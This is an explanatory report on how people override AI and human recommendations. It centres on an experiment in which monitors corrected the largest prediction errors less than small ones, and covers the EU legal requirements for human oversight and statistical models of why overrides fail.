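# Human overrides of AI recommendations: why the largest errors may be corrected least

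## What an override is and why a person is given one

A human override is a change that a person makes to an algorithm's recommendation before it becomes a decision. Suppose a statistical model predicts how an American high school student did on a nationwide maths test. It uses nine facts about the student, including their favourite subject, their family's socio-economic status and the number of their friends who are not going to college. The model predicts the 55th percentile, which means that the student did better than about 55 percent of test-takers. A person then reads the same facts, with 55 already in the answer box, and can submit that number or change it. The person thinks 55 is a little low and enters 60, but the student's true result was the 80th percentile.

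Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave people this task under two arrangements, though the 55, 60 and 80 used here are made-up values. In both, participants chose whether their recommendations should come from the model or from another person. Under full delegation, the recommendation was automatically submitted as the answer. In the human-in-the-loop arrangement, participants saw the recommendation first and could change it without restriction. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define a human in the loop as a decision-maker who keeps the discretion to override the AI system's initial recommendation, so someone who has never used that discretion is still in the loop. A person in this position can be called a monitor. The monitors in Sele and Chugunova's experiment did change recommendations, but they changed those furthest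 from the truth less often and by smaller amounts.

### Measuring an override

In the student's case, the recommendation, *r*, is 55. The override, *a*, is the final answer minus the recommendation, so *a* = 60 − 55 = 5. The error, *e*, is the true outcome minus the recommendation, so *e* = 80 − 55 = 25. After the override, an error of *e* − *a* = 20 remains, so the monitor has removed a fifth of the original error. The monitor did not know *e* at the time. Sele and Chugunova gave no feedback on accuracy during the task, because in many real uses of such systems nobody learns straight away whether a recommendation was right.

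The size of an override doesn't show whether the monitor moved the model's number up or down. If the monitor had entered 50, the override would have been −5, which also has a size of 5, but the remaining error would have been 30, worse than leaving the model alone. A monitor with a large average override size may therefore be reducing error a lot or increasing it a lot, and only a comparison with the true outcomes can show which.

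Over many cases, a study can also measure the override rate, the share of recommendations that the monitor changes at all. If a monitor reviews predictions for twenty students and changes twelve, the rate is 60 percent. If those twelve changes add up to 96 percentile points, the average override size is 8 among the changed cases and 4.8 across all twenty cases, with unchanged ones counted as zero. The second average is the first multiplied by the rate (0.60 × 8 = 4.8). It matters which average a study reports, because a monitor who moves every recommendation by 5 points and one who moves half of them by 10 behave differently but have the same average across all cases. When the recommendation is a choice, such as granting or refusing a loan, an override has no size, so only the rate can be measured.

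None of this shows how much the recommendation influenced the person. For that, researchers use a measure usually known as weight of advice, here the weight on the algorithm:

weight = (final answer − first estimate) ÷ (recommendation − first estimate)

The first estimate is what the person would have answered before seeing any recommendation. If the monitor had first guessed 70, then seen 55 and settled on 60, the weight would be (60 − 70) ÷ (55 − 70), or about 0.67: the monitor travelled two thirds of the way to the model. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the recommendation and a weight of 1 that they adopted it. (When the first estimate happens to equal the recommendation, the formula divides by zero and gives nothing.)

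In the student task nobody asks for a first estimate, and without one the weight is out of reach. The monitor who turned 55 into 60 might have privately thought 60 all along, which makes the weight 0. Or the monitor might have thought 85 and given up most of that view, which makes it 0.83. The formula rearranges to show the problem in general:

override = (1 − weight) × (first estimate − recommendation)

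A record of an override shows its size, but not how much the person disagreed with the recommendation or how much of that disagreement they gave up. Someone who leaves a recommendation unchanged may agree with it completely or may have given up all of their disagreement, and the data look the same in both cases.

The obvious remedy is to collect a person's own estimate before showing them the recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues call this set-up sequential, and call it concurrent when the recommendation is there from the start. The sequential version isolates the effect of the advice, but it has drawbacks: people may stick to their first guess, and many real decisions include no independent human judgment before the AI system comes in. Most studies use it anyway. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely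 on AI advice when they should. They found that 20 used a sequential procedure and 4 used a concurrent one (some used both). Much of what researchers know about reliance on AI therefore comes from people who had already committed themselves to an answer, unlike someone who sees a pre-filled box.

### Under-correction and the shrinking override

People can correct an error too little in two ways, which are easy to confuse. For example, two monitors might each face one recommendation that is off by 10 points and another that is off by 40, and both might adjust the recommendations in the right direction.

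| | Error of 10 | Error of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Under-correction:** override | 3 | 12 |
| Error left over | 7 | 28 |
| Share of error removed | 30% | 30% |
| **Shrinking override:** override | 3 | 2 |
| Error left over | 7 | 38 |
| Share of error removed | 30% | 5% |

The under-correcting monitor leaves most of both errors in place, but overrides the bigger mistake by four times as much. This is a weak safeguard, but the larger override still marks the larger error, so an organisation could compensate, for instance by sending every case with an override above 10 to a second reader. That wouldn't work with the shrinking override, because the worse recommendation gets the smaller override. Sorting cases from largest override to smallest would put the milder mistake first.

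The distinction matters most for explanations. Many things could keep people too close to a number they have been shown, and any of them would explain overrides of 3 and 12. Explaining overrides of 3 and 2 also requires a reason why the person's reaction falls as the mistake grows, which a general tendency to stick too close to recommendations doesn't provide. In an intermediate case, overrides of 3 and 6 remove 30 percent of the small error but only 15 percent of the large one. Under-correction has worsened, but the override has still doubled, and it counts as a shrinking override only when the override itself gets smaller or rarer.

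An average correction doesn't show whether overrides are smaller or rarer. Suppose that the 3 and the 2 are averages over many monitors, with unchanged cases counted as zero. It could be that 60 percent of monitors moved the milder recommendation by 5 points, while only 20 percent moved the worse one, by 10 points each. Or every monitor could have changed both recommendations but moved the worse one less. In the first case, too few people correct the worse recommendation, and in the second, their corrections are too small. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other.

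### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Research on how people treat algorithmic advice has found two opposite tendencies. Automation bias is following automated advice despite available information that it is wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation is therefore not automation bias if nothing in the case contradicts it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, for example, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect support from a supposed AI system affected people's judgments of a series of defendants. Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Sele and Chugunova trace the idea to experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people turned away from a superior algorithm once they learned that it could make mistakes. People who had seen no feedback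 on its performance were indifferent or preferred it.

The same person can show both tendencies, and an average will then conceal them. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong, and a monitor overrides 30, the same number as the model's errors. If 15 of those overrides fall on wrong recommendations and 15 on right ones, the monitor corrects 15 decisions and spoils 15, so the final accuracy is 70 percent, the same as the model's alone. With the same override rate, accuracy could be as high as 100 percent if every override fell on a wrong recommendation and as low as 40 percent if all fell on right ones. This is why Schoeffer and colleagues separate how much people rely on a system from how good the resulting decisions are, and why Raees and Papangelis treat appropriate reliance as an ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.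 For numerical recommendations, an average can also mislead because the overall override size can look reasonable even when monitors correct small errors too eagerly and let large ones through.

### Why the law wants a person there

Organisations have more than one reason to put a monitor between a recommendation and a decision. People may be more willing to use an algorithm that they can correct. The legal reasons that Sele and Chugunova mention are human agency and accountability, safeguards for the people affected, and quality control. A monitor might provide accountability without improving any decisions, because a manager who signs off every recommendation unchanged can still be the person who answers for the outcome. Quality control does require better decisions, though the monitor need not fix every error. Sele and Chugunova accept that one could reasonably define the job as an "emergency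 brake", where the monitor has to spot and correct large errors but can leave small ones alone.

European law contains both kinds of reason. The older provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The text as originally adopted, *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Even when an exception applies, the organisation must have safeguards, which may include a right to obtain human intervention.

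Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer could try to escape it by paying a clerk to click "approve" on every output. Regulators have said that this is not enough. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), requires meaningful rather than token oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The clerk must be able to override the output and must look at enough of the case to know when to do so. Article 22 brings a person in at two different moments. Before the decision, a monitor's real involvement means that the decision is no longer solely automated. Afterwards, someone subject to an automated decision may contest it, and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has explained that the organisation then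 owes human intervention only case by case. The experiments on overrides concern the earlier moment.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that included changes to the article's structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), written for a European network of digital rights groups, noted that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to have removed those changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before talks on a final text could start.

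Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for school admissions, hiring and credit scoring. The current consolidated text, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The stated aim of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements.

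The article also requires that the people assigned to oversight be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to detect anomalies, and to interpret its output correctly. They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also be able to bring the whole system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure, whereas an override lets them reject one recommendation and carry on with the next. For AI systems that identify people from biometric data, the Act generally also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

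Article 14 also names automation bias. The monitor must be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on. The article has no matching warning about algorithm aversion, so the legislators evidently worried more about monitors who do too little than about monitors who interfere with good advice. Their remedy is awareness, which the provider must enable. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds this remedy inadequate for the causes of the bias that lie in design and context. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the Act also requires more of overseers than the GDPR did, namely competence, training and authority.

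Article 14 does not set a measure of effectiveness, such as an override rate or a test of whether monitors catch large errors more reliably than small ones. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. When oversight consists of error detection, a person identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it. They argue that this succeeds only if the error is detectable, the overseer is able to detect it, and the available intervention works. The legal power to override partly meets the last condition.

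The duties are also not yet in force. When the Act was adopted in 2024, most of its high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include admissions, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already in use by then mostly fall outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

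## The experiment that found larger errors were corrected less

Sele and Chugunova ran their experiment online from 30 September to 11 October 2021. The 292 participants came from a subject pool shared by the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, a technical university. Just over half were ETH students, 62 percent were studying a science, technology, engineering or maths subject, and the average age was 24. Each participant had a 40 percent chance of being assigned to full delegation, where the recommendation became the answer, and a 60 percent chance of being assigned to the human-in-the-loop arrangement. Full delegation ended up with 108 people, so the evidence on overrides comes from the other 184.

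### The task and the payment

Each participant predicted the maths results of the same 20 real American students, in the same order. The students' data came from a public US study of high schoolers that began in 2009. The researchers explained every item in the student profiles, because few people in Switzerland know what the PSAT is (a practice version of an American college admission test).

The recommendations came either from a statistical model, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had built for an earlier study, or from another person. The researchers paid 200 US residents on Amazon's MTurk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to make predictions. They selected those within 2 percentiles of the model's prediction for the same student, so if the model predicted 55, the human prediction was between 53 and 57. The participants who received the recommendations didn't know about this matching.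 They knew that each source was off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, so they had no reason to think that the recommendations were nearly right.

The 20 students came in four blocks of five, and before each block participants chose the model or the person as their source. In the human-in-the-loop arrangement, they got their choice 60 percent of the time and the other source otherwise, which let the researchers check whether people handle advice better when they have chosen its source. The screen always named the source. The recommendation was already in the answer box, so submitting it unchanged was easiest.

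Participants were paid for accuracy, though. On top of 5 Swiss francs for taking part, each could earn a bonus for one of their 20 answers, chosen at random at the end. An answer within 5 percentiles of the student's true result earned 15 francs. The bonus fell by 3 francs for every further 5 percentiles, and an answer more than 25 percentiles off earned nothing. The average bonus was 6.10 francs. If the chosen answer was a recommendation that was 26 percentiles off, a participant who had accepted it would have earned nothing, while one who had moved it 10 percentiles in the right direction would have earned 6 francs. The incentive was weaker for the very worst recommendations, because someone who reduced an error from 45 percentiles to 30 would still have earned nothing.

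Without feedback, participants couldn't learn during the task which kinds of student the model tended to misjudge.

### How people treated the recommendations overall

Under full delegation, participants chose the model over the person 66 percent of the time, even though they knew the two were equally accurate on average. Being able to change the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points (p = 0.01). Most of the rise came from people who chose the model every time. Participants who could make changes were also more confident in their answers, at 48 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 41 for those who could not.

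On average, people made the recommendations slightly worse, although they were supposed to improve them. The mean error was 17.4 percentiles under full delegation and 18.0 in the human-in-the-loop arrangement (p = 0.04), a small increase of about 3 percent.

Accepting recommendations unchanged can't explain the loss in accuracy, because an unchanged answer is exactly as accurate as the recommendation. Monitors changed 63 percent of the recommendations, whether or not the box was pre-filled. Changes averaged 6.9 percentiles across all cases, counting unchanged ones as zero, or about 11 percentiles among the changed cases.

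Those averages also give a rough idea of how much of the monitors' adjustment helped. If every change had moved straight towards the student's true result and stopped at or before it, the mean error would have fallen by 6.9 percentiles, to about 10.5. If every change had moved away from the true result, the mean error would have risen to 24.3. It rose by 0.6, which implies that about 3.2 of the 6.9 percentiles of average movement went towards the true result and 3.7, slightly more than half, went away from it or past it. These figures are approximate because they use the delegation group's error as the starting point for the monitors.

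Choosing the source made no clear difference. Monitors who got the source they wanted changed 62 percent of recommendations, and those who got the other one changed 65 percent. Further checks did not confirm that gap, and the two groups were equally accurate. Monitors changed the model's recommendations as often as the other person's, but when they did, they moved the model's number less, by about 10.5 percentiles compared with about 11.4 for the person's.

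The participants still favored human oversight, although they got no feedback and so had no way of knowing how they had done. Asked how often a human needs to remain in the loop for important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average, and half answered above 85.

### Large errors and small errors

A monitor who adds a little error to decent recommendations, and so lowers average accuracy, could still be worth having if they catch the few disastrous ones. To check whether this was happening, Sele and Chugunova sorted the recommendations by their distance from the true result and classed the worst quarter, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. They classed all the others as small, though some were still sizable.

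| | Small errors (under 26) | Large errors (26 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 64% | 60% |
| Average override size, changed cases only | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| Average override size, unchanged cases counted as zero | 7.2 | 5.8 |

The first two rows are the reported results, with p = 0.02 for the difference in rates and p < 0.001 for the difference in sizes. The last row is the product of those rows. Monitors changed the worst recommendations less often, and by less when they did change them.

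Roughly 70% of the drop from 7.2 to 5.8 came from monitors making smaller changes when they intervened on large errors than on small ones. The other 30% came from their intervening less often on large errors.

The second row of the table covers only the cases that monitors chose to change, and the monitors who changed cases with large errors may not be quite the same people as those who changed cases with small ones. Regressions with individual fixed effects address this by comparing each monitor's responses to large and small errors. In these regressions, the odds of a change (changes divided by non-changes) were about 20 percent lower when the error was large. This estimate excludes six monitors who changed everything or nothing, since they offer no comparison. With unchanged cases counted as zero, the average override was 1.5 percentiles smaller for large errors, from a baseline of about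 7. Based on the standard error, the plausible range for this difference is roughly 0.9 to 2.1. An ordinary regression without fixed effects gives practically the same figure, so differences between monitors don't explain the pattern.

The cut-off at 26, which marks the worst quarter of errors, is arbitrary, but Sele and Chugunova report the same result under other definitions of a large error. They also found it when they dropped the categories and used the size of the error as a continuous measure. The larger the error, the less likely people were to intervene and the smaller their change. These checks don't show whether the response declines steadily or drops mainly at the largest errors, and they rely on the same 20 students as before, of whom only about five can have been in the large-error group.

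Monitors were also less likely to change recommendations that were themselves low (below the 42nd percentile) or high (above about the 65th). How high or low a recommendation is doesn't determine how wrong it is. But if the large errors in this set of students happened to fall on high or low recommendations, the apparently weaker response to large errors could partly reflect a reluctance to change such recommendations. The main regressions control for the source of the recommendation, but not for how high or low it was.

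### The same pattern with human advice

Monitors corrected large errors less whether the recommendation came from the model or from another person. In the fixed-effects regression, overrides of the model's recommendations were 1.4 percentiles smaller when the error was large, and overrides of the other person's recommendations were about 1.7 percentiles smaller. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance, so the data don't support the explanation that monitors corrected large errors less because they were impressed by an algorithm.

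The experiment could not have detected a small difference between the two sources of advice. The uncertainty around that 0.3-point gap is more than a percentile in either direction, nearly as large as the effect itself, so overrides might shrink somewhat more for one source than for the other. But the result does rule out an explanation that applies only to algorithms, because overrides would then not shrink at all with human advice. Sele and Chugunova report that people adjusted larger errors by less regardless of the source.

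### How bad the monitoring was

The students changed 60 percent of the badly wrong recommendations and 64 percent of the milder ones, with changes of 9.6 and 11.3 percentiles respectively. These differences are too small for someone watching them work to notice. But a safety mechanism should respond far more strongly to large errors than to small ones, so even a flat response would have been a failure. That the response didn't rise matters more than that it fell slightly, and this failure would remain even if the fall turned out to be a quirk of these 20 students.

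Signal detection theory offers a way to put a number on this. Psychologists use it to measure how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, separately from how willing they are to raise the alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same perspective to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Suppose that a large error is the signal and that changing the recommendation is the alarm. The hit rate is then the share of large errors that monitors changed (0.60), and the false-alarm rate is the share of small errors that they changed (0.64). Sensitivity, usually written *d′*, is

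*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For these rates:

*d′* = z(0.60) − z(0.64) = 0.253 − 0.358 ≈ −0.1

The monitors in Zurich scored −0.1, slightly worse than the 0 they would have scored by choosing cases to change at random. A monitor who changed 69 percent of the large errors and 31 percent of the small ones would score about 1.

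The same two rates show that participants pressed the button readily but for the wrong cases, so reluctance to intervene was not the problem. For a monitor with no leaning either way, the hit rate and false-alarm rate would average about 50 percent, and here both were well above that.

This way of counting is a little unfair to the monitors. A recommendation in the small-error group could still be 20 percentiles off, and changing it would not be a false alarm in the everyday sense. The calculation also counts only whether monitors made a change, not whether the change helped. It is a fair measure only of how well monitors directed their overrides to the recommendations that most needed attention.

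A quarter of the recommendations in the experiment contained a large error. The share works out at about 24 percent among the recommendations that monitors changed and about 27 percent among those they left alone. This matters to any organisation that hopes to use overrides as a warning, because a manager looking for large errors would have done marginally better by searching the recommendations that monitors had approved.

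The changes were also small relative to the errors. The smallest error in the group was 26 percentiles, so an average change of 9.6 percentiles in the right direction would remove at most about 37 percent of the error (9.6 ÷ 26) and leave the answer more than 16 percentiles off. For an error of 40, the same change would remove 24 percent. These figures apply only when the monitor changed the answer. If unchanged answers are counted as zero, the average change was 5.8 percentiles, or at most 22 percent of the error.

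The mean error was 17.4 percentiles overall and at least 26 for the worst quarter of recommendations, so it was at most about 14.5 for the other three quarters. Monitors moved these milder recommendations by an average of 7.2 percentiles, or about half their mean error or more. Relative to the size of the error, that is at least twice as far as they moved the worst recommendations. Some of that movement would have been in the wrong direction, but the comparison gives a sense of how poorly the adjustments matched the errors.

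### Where the "emergency brake" comes from

The phrase "emergency brake" became attached to this result fairly late. Sele and Chugunova first reported the finding in a working paper in November 2022, and in the abstract they wrote only that it raises concerns about the "monitoring ability" of a human in the loop. In the journal article of February 2024, they concluded more pointedly that the monitors "fail to serve as an 'emergency brake'" for the system. They used the phrase again in a summary for an Oxford law blog, where it was spelled "emergency break".

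The emergency brake is a good metaphor for what regulators want, but it implies a warning that the experiment didn't provide. A driver who pulls an emergency brake has seen something in the road, while the participants had a number and nine facts about a teenager, with no indication of when the number was badly wrong. The override rates don't show whether participants could have spotted the large errors from those facts.

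### What the authors explain and what they leave open

Sele and Chugunova don't really explain the central result. They mention automation bias in connection with a different finding, that monitors adjusted the model's numbers by less than the other person's. They also acknowledge that a pre-filled answer makes it easy to do nothing, but point out that most people changed it. A pull towards the default would in any case explain only why overrides are too rare in general, not why they become rarer as the error grows.

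The experiment could reveal little more about causes, because it varied only whether people could change the recommendation and whose recommendation it was. Every monitor answered in a box already filled in with the recommended number. No comparison group started with an empty box or gave its own estimate first. No group had extra information about the students, more time, or a stronger reason to check. Missing information, anchoring and effort therefore all remain possible explanations. Of the usual explanations, the experiment tested only deference, and only partly, by comparing sources of the recommendation.

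The paper includes two caveats. First, the researchers deliberately made the model and the human advisers equally accurate. Algorithms usually forecast better than people, so outside the laboratory a preference for human advice could reduce accuracy, which it didn't do here.

The second concerns who was monitoring and what they knew. Experts might make better corrections than students, but they might also throw away more of the value in the recommendations, since Sele and Chugunova point to earlier research in which experts relied on advice less than lay people did. The monitors in this experiment could also see and take in everything that the model used. A more complex system may use far more inputs than a person can process, and Sele and Chugunova suspect that this would make harmful interventions more likely. They say little about the opposite case, in which the monitor knows something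 important that the model doesn't. A caseworker who has just spoken to a family is in that position, and the experiment can't show how such a person would behave because its monitors and model shared the same nine facts.

The researchers therefore limit their conclusion to a trade-off. People are more willing to use an algorithm when they can change its recommendations, but the final decisions are less accurate. The researchers expect the balance to differ between settings, and they advise against making a human in the loop the default for every such decision.

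### Later research

Nobody appears to have published a replication or reanalysis of Sele and Chugunova's experiment as of December 2026. The direct evidence that people correct larger errors less in this task still comes from one sample of 184 people, mostly young and technically minded, looking at one set of 20 students.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the closest thing to a follow-up, an experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece that was designed for a different purpose. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10, with a label attributing the mark to either a colleague or an AI grader. The mark was always wrong. The teacher could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The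 teacher then gave their own mark.

Although the teachers were professionals and the error was in plain sight, somewhere between 46 and 64 percent of the original 3-point error remained after their review. Where the fair mark was 8, their marks were still off by an average of 1.4 points when the original was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points when it was labelled as the AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22 percent. Where the fair mark was 2, the remaining gap was 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI's, which is no real difference. The teachers had little at stake, since their only reward was a donation of 50 cents to charity for each completed survey, whatever mark they gave.

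The teachers clearly under-corrected, and ignorance of the error is a poor explanation. The experiment can't show whether overrides shrink as errors grow, because the recommendation was wrong by 3 points for every teacher. Testing that would require teachers to review marks with errors of different sizes, such as 1 point for some and 6 points for others. Goulas and colleagues list the size of the error among the things that future experiments could vary.

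## What the person could have known about the error

The Greek teachers could work out the fair mark from a list in front of them. The monitors in Zurich had only a student's profile and a prediction made from it, and perhaps nothing on the screen showed which predictions were badly wrong. If so, they failed to correct the large errors less because of how people treat recommendations than because they lacked the information to spot those errors.

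### Visible and unforeseeable error

A recommendation's error has a part that the monitor could have inferred and a part that they couldn't:

outcome = *r* + *v* + *u*

The error, *e*, is therefore *v* + *u*. The visible error, *v*, is the average error across all cases in which the monitor would see the same recommendation and the same facts. The unforeseeable error, *u*, is the rest of the error in the particular case.

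In the example that opened this report, the recommendation was 55 and the error was 25. Suppose that all the American students with the same nine facts scored at the 58th percentile on average. Then *v* is 3 and *u* is 22. A monitor who understood the profile perfectly would have entered 58 and still been 22 percentiles off. Those 22 percentiles might have come from an excellent teacher or some lucky guesses, and the profile mentions neither. The split depends on what information the monitor has. Someone who had seen the student's recent maths marks could have known about much more of the error. A careless monitor can still miss a large *v*, because *v* measures what the monitor could have known, whether or not they noticed it.

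The best override follows from this split. Suppose that the penalty for a wrong answer is the square of the remaining error, so that being 20 off costs four times as much as being 10 off. After an override of *a*, the remaining error is *v* + *u* − *a*. Averaged over all the cases that look the same, the penalty is

average of (*v* + *u* − *a*)² = (*v* − *a*)² + average of *u*²

The cross term, 2(*v* − *a*)*u*, disappears because *u* averages zero over those cases. The monitor cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when *a* = *v*, so the best override equals the visible error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version of this result: the best decision is the average outcome given everything the person has observed, and any other decision adds the square of its distance from that average to the expected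 squared error. For the student above, leaving the answer at 55 instead of entering 58 adds 9. Entering 75 would have been much closer to the truth for this student, but doing so for every student with that profile would add an average of 289 (17²).

Sele and Chugunova measured accuracy by plain distance and paid participants in steps, so the squared penalty is a simplification. With plain distance, the best answer is the median result among cases that look the same, which is close to the average unless the results are lopsided.

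Even a perfect monitor under-corrects by this standard. Large errors are usually large partly because of *u*, which the monitor rightly ignores. Suppose that *v* and *u* are unrelated and normally distributed, and that *v* accounts for a quarter of the variance in errors. The best override then averages a quarter of the error, or 2.5 for an error of 10 and 10 for an error of 40. In hindsight the monitor looks timid, although nobody could have done better. Overrides that are too small for the errors therefore don't show that the monitor was anchored, deferential or lazy, unless the error was visible, as it was for the Greek teachers. But a perfect monitor's overrides still grow with the error.

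### When the best override is no override

Suppose a monitor knows nothing that the model doesn't, and the model's predictions are neither too high nor too low on average among students with the same nine facts. Then *v* is close to zero in every case. The best policy is to change nothing, even the recommendation that turns out to be 40 percentiles off, because any change of size *a* adds *a*² to the average squared error.

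This is hard for a monitor to accept, because participants knew how inaccurate both sources were and so had good reason to think that the number in the box was wrong. But knowing that a number is probably wrong doesn't help a person correct it unless they have some idea whether it is too high or too low.

*v* may not have been close to zero in this experiment. The monitors could see everything that the model used, but they may have added some general knowledge, and the model may have missed patterns in its own data. A rough calculation suggests that the changes weren't completely blind. If the errors followed a normal curve with an average size of 17.4 percentiles, blind changes of about 11 percentiles in 63 percent of cases would have raised the average error by about 1.4 percentiles, but it rose by only 0.6. The monitors may have picked up a little visible error, though not enough to offset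 the harm done by the rest of their changes. They may also have been lucky, since a habit of raising predictions would have helped if most of these 20 students happened to do better than predicted.

Because the student data are public, someone could check this directly by fitting a more flexible model to the same nine facts for many students and seeing whether it predicts the original model's errors. If it doesn't, people could have detected almost none of the error from the profiles. Sele and Chugunova don't describe such a check in their article.

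### Counting the same evidence twice

Monitors changed most of the recommendations, even though the best policy was to change little or nothing. One possible reason is that they counted the same evidence twice. Suppose a student's favourite subject is maths, and the model has already raised its prediction because of this. The monitor sees a prediction of 55, thinks it is low for someone who likes maths, and adds 5 percentiles for a fact that the 55 already reflects.

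Amin and colleagues build a mathematical model of this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. The person in their model knows how reliable their own information is and how reliable the AI's is, but treats the two as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence. Reliability appears as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a source's error, so a higher precision means smaller errors. The person starts with some general knowledge of precision *τ*₀ (in the student task, for example, how American students do overall). Their own evidence has precision *τ*ₕ and the AI's has precision *τ*ₐ. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. With *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ + *τ*ₐ, the average squared error of the person's final answer is

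1/*T* + 2*λτ*ₐ/*T*²

The first term is the error they would make if the sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, which disappears when *λ* is zero.

To see the size of the penalty, suppose that *τ*₀ and *τ*ₕ are 1, *τ*ₐ is 2, and the AI has all of the person's evidence plus as much again. The overlap is then one half. The person using the AI has an average squared error of 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, compared with 0.5 for the person alone and 0.333 for the AI alone. The person therefore does better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI does on its own. The formula implies that the person will do worse than the AI whenever the AI already has all of the person's evidence, because the person can then only add weight to evidence that the recommendation already includes.

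This fits the small loss of accuracy in Zurich, where the monitors had the same evidence as the model, but the experiment can't confirm it because no group worked unaided.

When the overlap exceeds one half, a weak AI can leave people worse off than if they had never seen its advice. With *τ*₀ and *τ*ₕ still at 1 and an overlap of 0.75, the advice helps only if the AI is at least as precise as the person. The paper is purely theoretical, so for evidence that people neglect correlation, Amin and colleagues rely on earlier experiments, including Enke and Zimmermann's work on how people combine information from several sources.

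Correlation neglect can explain harmful overrides but not shrinking ones. If the recommendation is the AI's best prediction, the override in this model comes to

override = (*τ*ₕ/*T*) × (the person's own reading of the evidence − recommendation)

With the numbers above, the person moves a quarter of the way from the recommendation towards their own reading. When the AI already has all the person's evidence, the gap between that reading and the recommendation is unrelated to the remaining error, so overrides are as large for small errors as for big ones. When the person knows something the AI doesn't, the gap tends to be wider where the error is larger, so overrides grow with the error. The model therefore can't produce the pattern Sele and Chugunova found, in which overrides shrink as errors grow.

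### How overrides can shrink although nobody sees the error

If ignorance were the only cause, monitors would also change recommendations at the same rate whatever the size of the error. Monitors who can't tell good recommendations from bad will still change some, perhaps because a number looks odd or because they feel they ought to do something, but they can't single out the worst ones to leave alone. If the largest errors are corrected least, something else about the case must be associated with both larger errors and fewer changes.

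By definition, the unforeseeable error *u* averages zero among cases that look the same, so nobody can foresee its direction. But its typical size can differ from one kind of case to another. For example, results might vary widely for one kind of student and very little for another. If monitors tend to leave the AI's recommendations unchanged for the first kind, for whatever reason, the largest errors will get the smallest overrides.

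The reluctance to change low and high recommendations that Sele and Chugunova found could play this part. They counted the lowest and highest quarters as low and high, so about half of the students had a middling recommendation and half had a low or high one. The split of large errors between the two groups is invented here, and so are the rates and sizes:

| | Middling recommendations | Low or high recommendations |
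|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 | 10 |
| Students with a large error | 1 | 4 |
| Override rate | 68% | 58% |
| Average override size, unchanged cases counted as zero | 8.6 | 5.1 |

The monitors in this example treat all middling recommendations alike and all low or high ones alike, regardless of error. Of the 15 students with small errors, 9 have middling recommendations and 6 have low or high ones, so the override rate for small errors is (9 × 68 + 6 × 58) ÷ 15 = 64 percent. For the 5 students with large errors, it is (1 × 68 + 4 × 58) ÷ 5 = 60 percent. The same method gives average override sizes of 7.2 for small errors and 5.8 for large ones. These monitors don't know which recommendations are wrong, yet they produce the same figures as the real experiment.

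How plausible this explanation is depends mostly on how many of the five badly predicted students had low or high recommendations. If all five did, it would require only a modest difference in how monitors treated the two groups, about 6 percentage points in the override rate and 2 percentiles in the average override size. If only three did, it would require differences of about 30 points and 10 percentiles, which is hard to believe when the average override was 6.9 percentiles. So it can account for the whole result only if four or five did.

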